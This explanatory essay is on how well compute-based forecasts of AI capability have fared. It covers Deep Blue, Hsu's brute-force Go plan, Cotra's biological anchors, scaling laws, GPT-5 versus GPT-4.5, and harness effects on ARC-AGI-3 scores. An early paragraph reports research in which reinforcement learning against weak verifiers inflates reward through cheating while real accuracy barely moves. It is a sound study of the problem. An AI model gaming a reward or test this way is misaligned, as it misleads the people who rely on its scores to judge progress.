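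A verifier's error rates also change as models improve, because stronger models write more convincing wrong answers. Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who measured how many accepted programs were wrong. GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so most of its accepted programs are still correct.

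In a more extreme case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepted (f) rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing them improved. If p doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 at the same time and t stayed at 0.9, the limit would rise only from 55% to 62%. A forecaster who assumed that f stayed at 32% would expect 81%.

In reinforcement learning, the reward can be misleading. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with weak programming tests in which the training reward was inflated by 8.4 points while accuracy on separate problems barely changed. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, note that without an exact check, nobody can tell whether a rising reward reflects real improvement or successful cheating. They built tasks with an exact reward, trained models against seven kinds of degraded verifier and used the exact reward only for evaluation.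 Auditing each verifier before training and doing a short trial run let them predict which kind of failure would follow. A forecaster could use the same approach for other tasks, but would need at least some answers whose correctness is known independently of the verifier.

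## How forecasts built on compute have fared

The engineers behind Deep Blue published a forecast seven years before their machine beat the world champion. They gave the speed they expected, the rule they used to convert speed into rating points, and a date, so each step can be compared with what happened.

### Deep Blue

In January 1988, Garry Kasparov told a press conference that no computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later, Deep Thought, designed by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Deep Thought's designers then predicted how strong its successor would be in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990).

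Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, and its successor was supposed to examine more than a billion. The team used a rule drawn from earlier programs that each extra ply adds about 200 rating points and requires examining six times as many positions. By this rule, a thousandfold increase in speed is worth 3.9 plies, or about 770 points. The team predicted a gain of about 800 points, which would give the new machine a rating of 3400, 500 points above Kasparov's record. They thought it might beat him as soon as 1992. The rule amounts to about 257 points per tenfold increase in speed, more than the 200 sometimes attributed to this team.

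Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) used the same rule in *Deep Blue System Overview* to estimate the speed needed to match Kasparov. His rating was about 350 points above Deep Thought's, and they added 200 because he had studied the machine's games. Closing the 550-point gap would take three more plies, and therefore 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the speed, or about 150 million positions a second.

Deep Blue's designers planned for an effective speed of around a billion positions per second. The machine sustained only 200 million, as Hsu later wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), but that was still above the threshold. The 1995 calculation implied that Deep Blue would be about 80 rating points stronger than a well-prepared Kasparov and would score 3.7 points in six games. It won the May 1997 rematch with 3.5 points, according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, an archived Wikipedia article. Without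 the 200-point rating allowance for Kasparov's preparation, the same rule predicts a score of 5.0.

This close match is weak evidence for the rule, because six games give only a rough estimate of a rating difference and the allowance was a guess. Deep Blue also had a new evaluation function, which took up two thirds of its chips' area, so it differed from Deep Thought in more than speed. Hsu later called the rule "partly true", because better evaluation and more selective search had also added rating points. The predicted date was five years too early. Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction of a computer champion within ten years was thirty years too early, and it did not rest on a measured relation between speed and strength.

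Thompson's experiments with Belle suggested a more pessimistic forecast, because the gain per ply seemed to shrink beyond eight plies. But Hsu and colleagues found that the faster machines Deep Thought and Hitech played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. The curve was measured on Belle, so it could not include improvements made in later programs. Hsu and colleagues proposed that these programs searched more selectively, that Belle had not been optimised for greater speed, and that deep searches may need different chess knowledge.

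### Go by brute force

In 2007, the best Go programs still could not beat good human players. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hsu predicted that a machine using brute-force search could reach world-champion level within ten years.

He expected a new chip to search 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Running 480 of these chips together would multiply the speed by another 100, and so would ten years of hardware progress. The machine would then be about a million times as fast as Deep Blue, searching more than 100 trillion positions a second.

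Go has at least 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 38 in chess. Hsu planned to shrink the search tree with null-move pruning, in which the program imagines skipping its turn. If its position still looks good after a shallow search, it stops exploring that branch. Null-move and alpha-beta pruning together reduce the branching factor to roughly the fourth root of the number of moves, or 3.8 for 200 moves. A Go program could then search 12 plies, as Deep Blue did in chess, without more speed.

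Most of the extra speed would go to evaluation. To judge a Go position, a program has to work out which groups of stones can be captured, and Hsu estimated that doing this for one group takes a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. Several groups can affect each other, which could make the calculation impossibly large. He hoped that storing and reusing results would keep the total search close to the size needed for a single group. A millionfold increase in speed would then allow a full evaluation at the end of every branch. To predict playing strength from this, he assumed that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players.

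Numenware's blog reply, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, expressed doubt about the plan and called Monte Carlo search the most promising direction. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined that kind of search with neural networks. *Game over?* (2016), from the news agency AFP, reported AlphaGo's first victory over a professional, and that March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

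Hsu's date was right, but the result did not come from his method. According to DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its first match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu's machine would have searched very roughly a billion times as many positions per second as AlphaGo. Each of AlphaGo's evaluations took much more arithmetic, so the difference in operations would have been far smaller. A forecaster tracking search speed would have seen no sign that a champion-level program was close.

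### Biological anchors

Chess programmers could measure how much an extra ply of search improved play before they extrapolated. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had no comparable measurement for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In her draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), she used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it might take to train such a system with 2020 methods.

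One anchor is a human lifetime. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, it performs 10^24 in a person's first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Another is the computation done by all nervous systems during evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain. She estimated how much training data it would need by extrapolating from existing networks, and varied how long it would have to act before getting feedback on its performance.

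She then projected when developers could afford that much compute. She assumed a billion-dollar training run by 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that. Compute per dollar would double every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Weighting the anchors by how plausible she found them gave a median date of around 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the brain's total is a poor guide to what an AI will need. The amount needed depends on the method, and nobody knows which method will work. For example, a good estimate of the compute needed for brute-force Go would have been irrelevant to AlphaGo, which won by another method.

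Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were still useful as a rough bound, because if a known method would work with a certain amount of compute, a better method could only bring the date forward. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, but it assumes that the known method would work with that much compute.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay turned to chess for evidence on whether methods or hardware matter more. One comparison used Hippke's measurements and Fritz, the program that won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship. A competitor could have won that title with about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute by using modern algorithms, or for less than a thousandth of the cost by running the old algorithms on modern hardware. By this measure, hardware progress mattered far more. But if the target is the playing strength of 2015, software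 looks more important, because the old algorithms could barely reach it with any amount of compute.

A toy formula from the same discussion shows how both can be true. Leaving out constants, suppose that

Elo = log(log(compute)) + t,

where t is time and the second term represents better software. If compute grows as e^t, the first term becomes log t, and the rating rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The 1/t comes from hardware and the 1 from software. Hardware therefore contributes more until t = 1, and software contributes more afterwards. A historian's answer depends on the period they choose.

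In chess, better methods cut the hardware needed 50-fold over two decades, which suggests that they do not make hardware irrelevant. This did not settle the dispute, because the basic design of a chess program had been known since 1950, while Yudkowsky was concerned with methods that nobody had yet found. One commenter thought that for human-level AI, software could change the hardware needed by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

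In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra brought her median for transformative AI forward to about 2040. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, and that training on shorter tasks might be sufficient to produce it.

Cotra's assumption about spending has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at about $500 million, half of what she expected for 2025. Her growth rates look much too low. Together they imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, whereas Genewein and colleagues' 2026 figures imply about elevenfold. Effective compute would take 25 years to grow by ten orders of magnitude at Cotra's rate, and less than ten years at theirs. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic progress. The anchors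 are harder to check, because reaching a given amount of compute sooner does not show that this amount is enough.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Forecasts have done better when developers kept the training method fixed and predicted loss. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of internal code by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

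Compute can predict aggregate test scores too, though less precisely. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimated the relation between compute and benchmark scores from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Its scores were on the Llama trend or somewhat above it.

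The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allows a similar check. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 with 8 billion parameters and 129.0 with 405 billion. If both learned from the same amount of text, the larger model used about 50 times the compute, so each tenfold increase added about 8 points. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4, which scored 126.2, this slope predicts a score of about 134. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, so the forecast from compute alone would have been less than four points too low. The slope is uncertain, because the 90% interval for the smaller Llama runs from 104 to 121, and better methods since GPT-4 should also have raised GPT-4.5's score.

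### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

This approach failed with the next model. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. Continuing that trend would have meant pre-training GPT-5 with about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

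GPT-5 still scored 150 on the index, 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5. At 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain should have required about 35 times as much.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. Epoch estimated a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute, though the figure is uncertain and depends on the benchmark.

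OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but a scaling law can't predict whether a company will choose to. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because it lacked the time, data and compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors.

Reasoning may not be the whole explanation. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates that the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 used 100 to 200 times less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Both score above GPT-4.5 on the index, at 142.0 and 140.6 respectively. Kimi K2 is not a reasoning model, but its lead is small enough that the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the compute figures are one forum writer's estimates.

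Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a year later, but the model's performance alone can't show whether the prediction was right.

### Faster growth since 2024

The index as a whole has also risen faster than its earlier trend. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. At the old rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 in April 2024 to about 145 by June 2026. The best model that month, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, so the actual gain was twice the predicted one.

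Faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI capabilities. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Developers began using more inference compute at about the same time, so the timing alone can't separate their effects.

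Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and measuring how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the future rate of improvement is uncertain.

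The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though the data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress may have sped up less in fields where answers can't be checked reliably.

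### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

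| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

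With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than it scored at the highest setting without the adapter. With the Standard harness, the best result was also the cheapest, so spending more on inference did not improve the score. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Preserving the model's reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness had discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the official score understated its model's ability, but ARC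 Prize's own tests of Astra support the explanation.

Gains from a better model are easy to confuse with gains from a different test setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still far above Sol's score, but the remaining 37 points came from changing the harness and the reasoning setting.

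### Sources of error

The simplest error is to leave out some of the compute. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. A developer may also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear how much of the large model's training compute should count toward the smaller model's total.

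A slope extended beyond its data can predict too much improvement or too little. With Stockfish 8, where only the number of nodes changed, the slope from shorter searches predicted far too much. Belle's curve and the index's growth before 2024 predicted too little, because developers changed their methods as well as their compute.

Cotra's forecast shows the risk of assuming a constant multiplier for better algorithms, but extrapolating from a recent, faster rate could cause the opposite error. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning can grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months. The total compute budget would then limit it, so a forecaster who extended the earlier rate for several years would predict far too much growth.

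Astra's six scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter are all between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the benchmark is nearly saturated. A much stronger model could hardly score higher, and the benchmark could no longer be used to measure how much additional compute helps. ARC Prize says the result does not show that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations.

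Hsu's Go forecast doesn't fit any of these categories. He counted the compute his design needed and allowed for faster hardware, and a champion program appeared within the ten years he predicted. The forecast was right about the date, although nobody built the machine it described.
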